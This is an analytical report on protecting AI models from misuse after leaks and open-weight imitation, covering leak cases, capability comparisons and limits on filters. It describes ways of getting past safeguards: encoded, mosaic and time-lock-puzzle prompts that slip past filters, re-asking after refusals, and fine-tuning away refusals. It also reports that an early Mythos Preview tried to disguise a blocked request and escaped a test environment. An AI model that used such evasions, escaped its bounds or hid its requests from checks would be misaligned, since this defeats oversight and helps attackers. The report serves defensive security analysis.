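# How far developers can protect AI models from misuse after leaks and open-weight imitation

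## What developers protect and what can get out

Companies that build AI models try to keep people from using them for cyberattacks, weapons and other serious harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, scan what users type and what the models answer, check who their customers are, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Hardening means any such measure that makes a developer's model harder to misuse. A leak of the model's code, its design or the trained model itself can undercut hardening by giving attackers something to study. Another company may also undercut it by publishing a model of similar ability that anyone can download and run without the same protections.

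A clear example involving hacking came in April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human steering. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside analysis, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model around seven months ahead of trend.

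In August the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the download for two weeks of testing before releasing it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays figures from Anthropic researchers who compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which requires building a complete attack on a known bug in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, a difference too small to mean much.

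The models' protections differed far more than their capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tried. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the contrast. Z.ai's own capability results are less favorable to GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai claimed a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Those percentages are so far above Anthropic's that the two companies must have run or scored the test differently.

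A more independent comparison came in December from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports how a downloadable model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI performed on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. On one small corporate network, Kimi completed three full attacks in ten attempts and Mythos 5 completed two in ten, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they put both in the same class. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run. The networks had no human defenders, so the result is little guide to how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

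How much, then, did Anthropic's restrictions still protect anyone from?

### The parts of a model and the two kinds of safeguard

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, almost all of them weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The architecture is the network's design, which sets how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. The architecture has no abilities without the weights.

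The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding. A model on its own turns text into text, and the harness lets it open files, run programs and try again after a failure. Anthropic's researchers used a harness when Mythos Preview found the browser flaws.

A hosted model's weights stay on servers its developer controls, so users reach it only through an interface. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights. Open source is a broader term that also covers things like training data and source code.

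Built-in safeguards are protections trained into the model's weights. One kind makes the model refuse harmful requests even when it has the knowledge to answer them. The other aims to keep the model from learning hazardous information by filtering it out of the training data. External safeguards are measures that the host runs outside the model, namely classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous inputs or outputs), monitoring, identity checks and bans.

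Mythos Preview shows how far a host can adjust external safeguards. Anthropic ran classifiers that sorted suspicious use into three grades: work with almost no benign purpose, such as writing computer worms; risky work with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic used the classifiers only to monitor its vetted partners, since they had good reason to build exploits. For later models on general release, it planned to block worm-writing and most exploit development. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released for general use in June, came with safeguards against hacking infrastructure, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Baptista and Chen describe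 Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards.

Attackers can get past a model's safeguards in two basic ways, jailbreaking and tampering. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block, and anyone who can send the model a prompt can attempt one. Tampering means changing the model's weights or internal workings to remove the safeguards, which generally requires having the weights. It is usually done by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples.

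### Degrees of exposure

"The model leaked" can mean very different things. The table lists types of exposure roughly from least to most serious. The system prompt, in the first row, is the set of instructions that a host places before every conversation. The training recipe is the full account of the data, methods and practice tasks that produced the weights.

| What the outsider holds | Safeguards they can see | Can they test them offline? | Can they switch them off? |
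|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Written rules, such as topics to decline | Only on some other model | No, the host keeps sending the prompt |
| Harness code | Permission checks, limits on tools, any filter in that code | Yes for the checks, with another model attached | Only in their own copy; checks on the host's servers keep running |
| Architecture | None | No | No |
| Training recipe | How the developer taught refusals and which data it left out | Only on a model they train themselves | Only by training a new model without them |
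| Access to the running model | The effects: refusals, blocked answers, bans | No, every attempt passes through the host | No, though a jailbreak may get past them |
| Weights | All built-in safeguards, down to their inner workings | Yes, without limit and unobserved | Yes: external ones do not travel with the weights, and tampering can remove built-in ones |

Harness code is more useful to an attacker than a system prompt because it contains some real safeguards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode that checks the model's actions before they run. Anthropic reports that, in one internal episode, this mode stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with elevated permissions, then blocked the model's attempt to disguise the request. Someone with the code for such a check could look for a disguise it misses. They would still need a capable model to connect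 to the harness, and if that model is hosted, they would also have to get past the host's own classifiers.

A model's architecture matters less than its reputation as a trade secret suggests, as GLM-5.3 illustrates. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had been downloadable since June, so its design was already public. Yet GLM-5.2 scored zero on the 100 harder exploitation tasks, while GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two models have the same base and that all the gains came from post-training, the refinement that follows initial training. Axios adds that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

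A leaked recipe could therefore help a competitor a good deal, provided the competitor has the computing power to follow it. The competitor could also skip the safeguards, because developers add refusal to a model that can work without it. Anthropic, for example, keeps a "helpful only" version of its model without any safeguards during training, for testing.

Access to the running model is an odd entry in a list of leaks, since every paying customer has it. Customers can probe for jailbreaks and collect answers, but they do so on the host's machines, where the host can monitor them. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers modify the model as well as query it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several demonstrations of tampering used such services.

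### Why the weights are the dividing line

In every row of the table except the last, the host still controls the underlying model. It can monitor use, patch weaknesses, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do none of this to copies people have already downloaded.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working and spreading. Governments can also order a developer to end hosted access. In June 2026, Martin reports, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic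 bar foreign nationals from Mythos. A comparable order could not cut off access to copies of GLM-5.3 on private machines.

Publishers can sensibly ship filters with the weights for the benefit of honest users, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. They also write that an attacker can undo any model's built-in safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make the job onerous. It was not very onerous for GLM-5.3, whose safeguards cost about $1,200 to remove, according to Vonk. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to modify the model at all. In the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers just asked again a few times.

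Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5.3 on its own servers for two weeks before releasing them. During that time, selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments, and the company promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the standing registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay gave Z.ai time to test the model and strengthen the safeguards it could build in, but the company's control ended when it released the weights.

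Many users want this permanence. The benefits AISI lists are private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, a base that no provider can alter or retire, and safety research that requires the weights. People abroad who depended on Mythos in June experienced the risk of relying on a model that its provider controls.

Theft of a model's weights weakens protection more than hosting the model does, but less than publishing the weights. A thief with a private copy escapes every external safeguard, while everyone else still has to use the model through its host. This is why developers guard weights more closely than anything else. When an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment and reached the internet, Anthropic stressed that the model had not shown any ability to reach its own weights, which it would need to run independently of the company.

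### The argument that hardening achieves little

A pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Exposure makes a model's own safeguards easier to defeat. The more an outsider knows or holds, the less the safeguards are worth.
2. Imitations let attackers go elsewhere. An imitation is an open-weight model with abilities similar to a hosted model's, whether its makers trained it independently or by distillation, that is, on the outputs of the other model.
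3. Therefore further hardening by the developer achieves little.

Lawfare, a national-security publication, interprets a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence partners as a concession that nobody can restrict AI's offensive cyber abilities to well-intentioned users any longer, and it agrees with that assessment.

Premise one depends on a leak, a theft or a deliberate release, but premise two does not, since GLM-5.3 appeared even though Anthropic had kept its own weights private. A developer with perfect secrecy would therefore still face premise two, which its security team can do less about.

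Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because each premise is a matter of degree. "Easier to defeat" could mean an afternoon's work or a year's. An imitation matches a particular hosted model, and that model's developer has usually built a better one since. Martin notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on AISI's hardest range, while two newer OpenAI models had already succeeded. Safeguards on those newer models still restricted access to a capability that no downloadable model in the comparison had.

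Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Likewise, hardening a model can prevent only the harm that attackers would do with it and could not do with the best unguarded alternative. There is almost none of this harm to prevent when the two are equally capable, but there may be a great deal for as long as the hosted model is well ahead. The capability gap is this lead, measured as the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it.

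The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do with the time. Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which is sceptical of the alarm over open weights, asks how much of the most important software people can fix in that time, and what will never get fixed. Answering that requires knowing how many of the vulnerabilities the software's owners had repaired before GLM-5.3 came out, not just how many were found.

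Four kinds of evidence bear on premise one. Theory can show whether a safeguard could in principle hold against someone who knows how it works. Leak cases show what outsiders obtained and did with it, though only for leaks that became public. Tests on hosted models measure how hard a jailbreak is without inside knowledge, and tests on open weights measure what attackers gain from having the full model. Comparing these two kinds of test comes closest to measuring the effect of exposure, but the comparison is rough because the tests rarely use the same model.

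On premise two, studies of distillation help show how cheaply a rival can copy an ability, and measurements of the capability gap help show how soon an imitation appears by any route. Evidence on whether attackers switch to the imitation has to come from records of real misuse. These records are biased toward hosted models, because hosts can see criminals on their own servers, while nobody monitors private copies of open-weight models. Policy experience bears directly on the conclusion, because export controls, vetted access and delayed releases are all attempts to make the lead last longer or matter more.

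## Theory: what secrecy and filtering can guarantee

Cryptographers assume that the design of their systems will leak. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the system could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its key, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The key is a short secret that the correspondents share and can easily change. Petitcolas concludes more broadly that any security system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace.

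Hiding the rest of the design still has some value. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that an attacker who doesn't know how a system works must first find out, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection.

### What would be the key?

For a hosted model, Kerckhoffs's principle raises an awkward question. If everything else leaked, which secret would still keep the safeguards working?

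Model weights make a poor secret key, even though they are the obvious candidate. They are enormous, and replacing them requires training another model, which would not disable a stolen copy. Keeping the weights secret also doesn't stop jailbreaks.

Account credentials are much more like cryptographic keys, because they are short, random and replaceable in minutes. But they only control who can use the model, so they don't stop a customer with a valid account from asking for help with an attack.

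That leaves the classifier's threshold, the score above which the host blocks a request. The host can change it quickly, but attackers can estimate it by watching which requests get through, and a stricter setting blocks more honest users. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers set their filters to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. A cipher has no such trade-off, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work of guessing the key but adds almost no work for the people using it.

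The analogy with cryptography also fails at a more basic level. A cipher keeps a message from everyone who lacks the key, whereas a hosted model has to serve strangers, some of them hostile, and withhold only harmful help, which nobody has defined exactly. Hall and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems and their guardrails to score well on a numerical measure, and people who know the measure can game it, so disclosure by itself can make the system less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this in security research.

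Some researchers have tried to publish weights in a protected form that lets people use a model without fully controlling it. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* applied formal security definitions, modelled on those in cryptography, to one prominent scheme, TaylorMLP. The scheme failed because an attacker could extract the parameters it was supposed to hide.

So a host that lets the public use its model depends heavily on its filters to recognise harmful requests and answers. Two theoretical results show limits on how well any filter can do this.

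### Filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter could reliably separate permitted from forbidden text by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models can write programs, so no filter can always tell malware from harmless code.

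The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also puts no lower limit on a filter's average error rate, because a filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts that almost nobody ever asks for. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, though it may be hard to find.

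However, a low average error rate offers little protection against someone looking for the errors. Suppose a fraction α of uses come from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed. Amer and colleagues note that the expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, no matter how well the filter does on ordinary traffic.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument holds even for outputs of limited length. A user can tell the model to encode its answer with a code the user can reverse. The encoded answer has the same content, so a filter based on meaning should block it too. But any harmless-looking output stands for a forbidden text in some code. A filter that checks only the output can't determine which code the user chose, so to be consistent it must block everything or allow everything.

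This proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes, but Glukhov and colleagues admit that 2023 models could not always do so. The proof also covers only filters that check the output alone. A host that also reads the prompt may spot the encoding instructions.

A third weakness, which affects every kind of filter, is that a user can split a forbidden task into permissible requests. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but ordinary software also needs many of its individual functions. A user could request those functions in separate conversations and assemble the program at home. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) explains that an output filter may catch a jailbreak, because a jailbreak must still get a forbidden answer out of the model, whereas every answer to a mosaic prompt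 is permissible.

However, the attacker has to know how to divide the task and put the pieces back together, so splitting helps a competent attacker more than a novice. In the extreme case, a user could build any forbidden text by asking for one letter at a time, but would need to know the text already. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that hosts should treat misuse as a security problem, using access controls and user monitoring to limit a risk they cannot eliminate.

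Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce one type of rule, a ban on a fixed list of actions, if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. A host might meet these conditions for tools running on its own servers, but it loses that control once a customer copies code to another machine.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The second result concerns computing power. Hosts want filters to be fast and cheap, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes them as making quick decisions to accept or reject, based on fairly shallow analysis. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a filter can protect a model that does far more computation. They add that a filter as powerful as the model would be rather pointless, because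 the developer could offer the filter to customers instead, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution to the puzzle is r^(2^t) mod n, which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n.
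2. Knowing p and q, the attacker can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.
3. The attacker uses the solution to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
4. A language model makes random choices as it writes. The attacker uses these digits in place of the random choices to generate an ordinary-looking prompt.
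5. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. The filter doesn't have time for t squarings, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

If time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models this attack beats every filter that runs significantly faster than the model. The attacker needs to know roughly how much computation the filter can do, but not how it works. The attack therefore works equally well whether the filter's design is secret or leaked.

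The obvious weakness is that Ball and colleagues invented the target model, which checks its prompts for hidden puzzles. Ordinary models don't do that, so a real attacker would usually have to include decoding instructions in the prompt, where a filter could detect them. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone filtering a model they cannot see inside has to be ready for any model.

Cruder versions of the attack have worked on commercial products. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes researchers who hid prompts in a simple substitution cipher. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the prompts through, and the models decoded and answered them.

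*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their paper, added tests with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's filter, Llama Guard, let 34% of them through in plain text and 88% when the researchers shifted each letter three places along the alphabet. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%. Both filters were small, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma already missed most of the plain prompts, so these results are a poor guide to the best commercial filters.

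Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, which check the model's answers, and it holds even for a filter that does more computing than the model. But the theorem applies to harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure directly, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this condition is needed because a filter that could compute the measure of harm could use it to block harmful answers. Where harm is easy to recognise, Ball and colleagues call output filters trivial to build. Plain instructions for making a nerve agent are presumably among the easier cases. Exploit code is harder to judge, because someone testing their own network may need exactly the same code as a criminal.

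The theorems assume that the filter can't see the model's internal workings, but the host can use one that can. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers combined ordinary classifiers with linear probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity as it runs. They tested the combination on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that a probe and a classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two classifiers were. A probe may detect a hidden request after the model has decoded it, with little extra computation. Nobody has proved this approach secure, but none of these theorems rules it out.

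### The cost ceiling on built-in safeguards

Once outsiders have a model's weights, only its built-in safeguards remain, and the cost of defeating them has an upper limit. Let R be the lowest cost of getting a blocked or missing ability out of a safeguarded model, and T the cost of training that ability into a comparable model from scratch. R can never exceed T, because an attacker could always do the training instead.

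R is usually far below T for refusals, as it was for GLM-5.3, because the model already has the ability they block. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data can raise R, because the attacker has to teach the model something new. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way withstood up to 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of hostile fine-tuning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the filtering was responsible.

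T can be less than the cost of training a whole new model. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability in post-training, so if Z.ai had left that ability out, an attacker with the same base model could have added it for at most the cost of post-training. A lone criminal might still be unable to afford this, but a state or a rival lab probably could. T also tends to fall as training methods improve.

### A simple model of substitution

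Attackers can avoid both costs if someone else publishes a model that already does what they want. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues against relying on safeguards alone, partly because some developers will always release models without them. A simple model shows how such releases affect the value of hardening.

Each harmful task has a level, which is the least ability a model needs to be useful for it. An attacker takes the cheapest route to a model that is capable enough. We assume for now that anyone can use open-weight models, that running them costs nothing and that their safeguards don't work. A hosted model's safeguards then matter only for tasks whose level is above the best open-weight model's ability but not above the best hosted model's. No model can help with tasks above that range.

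Take a task at level 60. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Month | Best hosted model | Best open-weight model | Cheapest route for the level-60 task | Tasks that hardening protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 45 | Jailbreak the hosted model | Levels 46 to 60 |
| April | 66 | 52 | Jailbreak the hosted model | Levels 53 to 66 |
| July | 72 | 60 | Download the open-weight model | Levels 61 to 72 |
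| October | 78 | 66 | Download the open-weight model | Levels 67 to 78 |

Hardening can protect the level-60 task for six months at most. A safeguard the developer adds in June protects it for one month, and one added in August doesn't protect it at all. But by July the same safeguards protect tasks up to level 72, which no model could have helped with in January. Individual tasks lose their protection over time, but some tasks remain protected as long as hosted models stay ahead. The real lead may be shorter than six months, since GLM-5.3 came about four months after Mythos Preview.

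Few safeguards stop everyone. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes $20,000 worth of effort. An attacker willing to spend $50,000 will go ahead in January, while one willing to spend $5,000 will wait until July. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this for real systems. The developer pays testers to get past the safeguards, records how long they take, and compares that with how much time would-be attackers are likely to spend. Doubling the cost of a jailbreak helps only if some attackers would pay the old price but not the new one.

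### Relaxing the assumptions

**Running costs.** Attackers must buy or rent expensive hardware to run large open-weight models. Suppose the level-60 task costs $2,000 on an open-weight model, and jailbreaking the hosted model costs $500. Even after July, the developer can raise the attacker's cost by hardening the hosted model, but only to $2,000, because the attacker can then switch to the open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's cheap attacks in AISI's tests suggest that this limit will be very low for some tasks.

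**Skill.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and it identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. An unskilled attacker may get the substitute well after July. But the delay can be short, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else. Ball and colleagues ran their filter tests on models whose refusals had already been removed in this way.

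Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models these differences by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. With his illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders would. Withholding a model could therefore delay the people who fix software longer than the people who attack it. This doesn't settle whether the developer should release the weights, since a release would also help opportunistic attackers who had no other route. The rates are also assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy depends heavily on the values he chooses.

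**Fear of detection.** Hosts can report users to the police as well as ban them. Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as lost time. Their testers keep their accounts, but each time the host would have banned them, their recorded time increases by the estimated time needed to get around the identity checks. An attacker who fears arrest may choose an open-weight model even when it is more expensive to use. Before July, this fear could make the attacker give up on the level-60 task or wait, but after July it mostly leads them to switch to an open-weight model, where the host can't see them.

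**Partial substitutes.** Commey assumes that a substitute is either adequate for a task or not, though he allows that a model might be good enough to find vulnerabilities but not to carry out an intrusion by itself. In practice, attackers can make up for a model's shortcomings with their own work or by using two models together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an automated form of the mosaic attack, in which one component splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, a strong model answers them, and another component combines the answers. An unguarded open-weight model could do the splitting and combining. In April, a level-52 open-weight model and a level-66 hosted model might together manage the level-60 task, three months before any open-weight model could do it alone. The attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak, and the host could stop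 the attack only by recognizing that the separate questions were related.

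## Case reports: what past leaks gave away

### Weights: LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, on March 3, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. Torrents let users pass files directly to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to take down. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* identifies the files as the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the smallest and largest in the family. Someone also proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to save bandwidth.

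Most of LLaMA's protection came from the application form for access. Meta had trained the models to continue text and had done little to teach them to refuse requests. The leak therefore bypassed an access control, but it doesn't show how well built-in safeguards hold up once a model's weights are public.

Users adapted the files quickly. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Stanford researchers then published a recipe for turning the 7-billion-parameter version into a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. The researchers got their copy from Meta, but hobbyists could use the same recipe on the leaked copy. Many later chatbots were trained on ChatGPT's answers and learned its refusals too. In May the developer Eric Hartford deleted the refusals from one of these training sets and used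 the rest to train a chatbot that mostly didn't refuse requests.

Meta got some links removed but couldn't recall the files. In July 2023 it let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, and after that the leaked models offered little that people couldn't get legally.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the name "miqu-1-70b". Its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's hosted models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to save space, with some loss of quality. Users converted the files into a format suited to further training, then fine-tuned them and blended them with other models,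 largely for fiction and role play. Mensch also said the files carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Mistral didn't press for removal, and Mensch suggested only that the uploader might credit the company.

Neither leak released the best model of its day. Eleven days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, OpenAI launched GPT-4, which was far more capable. Someone looking for help with a serious attack had more to gain from jailbreaking GPT-4 than from downloading LLaMA.

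The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with that finding only if "theft" means breaking in, since people with authorised access seem to have passed both models on. No theft or leak of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed since then.

The nearest case in 2026 involved Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October, intruders used its internal credentials to reach customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Fireworks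 has not publicly identified the models or what they could do. At least one affected customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, so the stolen weights may have been variants of models that anyone could already download.

### Harness code: Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic shipped version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a file that turns the compressed code customers run back into the code the programmers wrote. VentureBeat reported that this exposed 512,000 lines in 1,906 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the find on X, and copies spread within hours. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The leak included no customer data, credentials or model weights. An early version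 of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

Anthropic tried to contain the copies and largely failed. According to *Inside Claude Code*, users had already copied the code more than 40,000 times when Anthropic pulled the original. Anthropic then sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations because the repository named in the notice was linked to Anthropic's own public Claude Code page. Anthropic withdrew the notice for all but that repository. By then programmers had used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, and those rewrites were spreading too. Analysts at Gartner, a technology research firm, also thought Anthropic's legal position was weakened because US copyright law requires a human author and Anthropic had said AI wrote 90% of Claude Code.

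The code revealed a lot about one type of safeguard, which mainly protects the person using Claude Code. More than 40 tools each had their own permission checks, and 2,500 lines of code put every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) through 23 checks. If a programmer opens a project that contains hidden hostile instructions and the model mistakes them for the programmer's own, the checks are meant to stop the resulting command before it damages the computer. According to VentureBeat, the code also included warnings about patterns that attackers had been able to exploit in the past. Jun Zhou, of the security company Straiker, concluded that the readable code made several attacks of this general kind practical.

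Those attacks had been possible before, but they took more work. Claude Code runs on customers' machines, so every customer already had the program in compressed form, with its text strings readable. A patient attacker could have worked out the checks from that. VentureBeat judged that the readable source made this research unnecessary. This is an example of exposure making a safeguard easier to defeat, although nobody has measured how much easier.

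Other safeguards are meant to stop Claude Code's own user from attacking somebody else. These are mostly refusals trained into the model and classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers. The leak did not include the model's weights, and no published analysis has reported finding the classifiers in it. The leak did reveal a feature that planted decoy data to hinder attempts to copy the model. Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards, but he gave no example of anyone doing it.

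Anthropic could repair much of the damage by changing the program. It had released more than a dozen versions of Claude Code in March alone, so it could fix a known hole in a check quickly. The overall design is harder to replace, and competitors can keep learning from it. Nolan notes that some of Claude Code's ability comes from the harness, so a rival could get better results from another model by attaching a similar one. But an open-source harness, OpenCode, was already available to rivals. Researchers at the startup Vidoc Security Lab used it with models on general sale to look for software flaws of the kind Anthropic had advertised. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* reports their conclusion that serious AI-assisted work of this sort was no longer confined to one company.

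### Access: Claude Mythos Preview

The same article, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), is mainly about a leak of access. It relays Bloomberg's reporting that a handful of people in a private Discord group began using Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, which gave the group a way in through an outside vendor's systems. The group also guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. It knew about Anthropic's practices from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. A seemingly trivial naming format thus helped expose a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

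Kerckhoffs's principle implies that security here shouldn't have depended on an address people could guess. The vendor's permissions were the real access control, and a contractor's legitimate role helped the group get past them.

The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no sign of any effect on its own systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from journalists, in which case its monitoring had missed the group until then. A host can't cut off intruders until it notices them, which is hard when they ask ordinary questions through a legitimate vendor's account.

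Anthropic's classifiers might not have stopped them from doing harm either, because they only flagged suspicious use by vetted partners and didn't block it. Whether the vendor's environment had the same settings is unknown, but an intruder who gets in through a trusted customer may well face only the restrictions that customer does.

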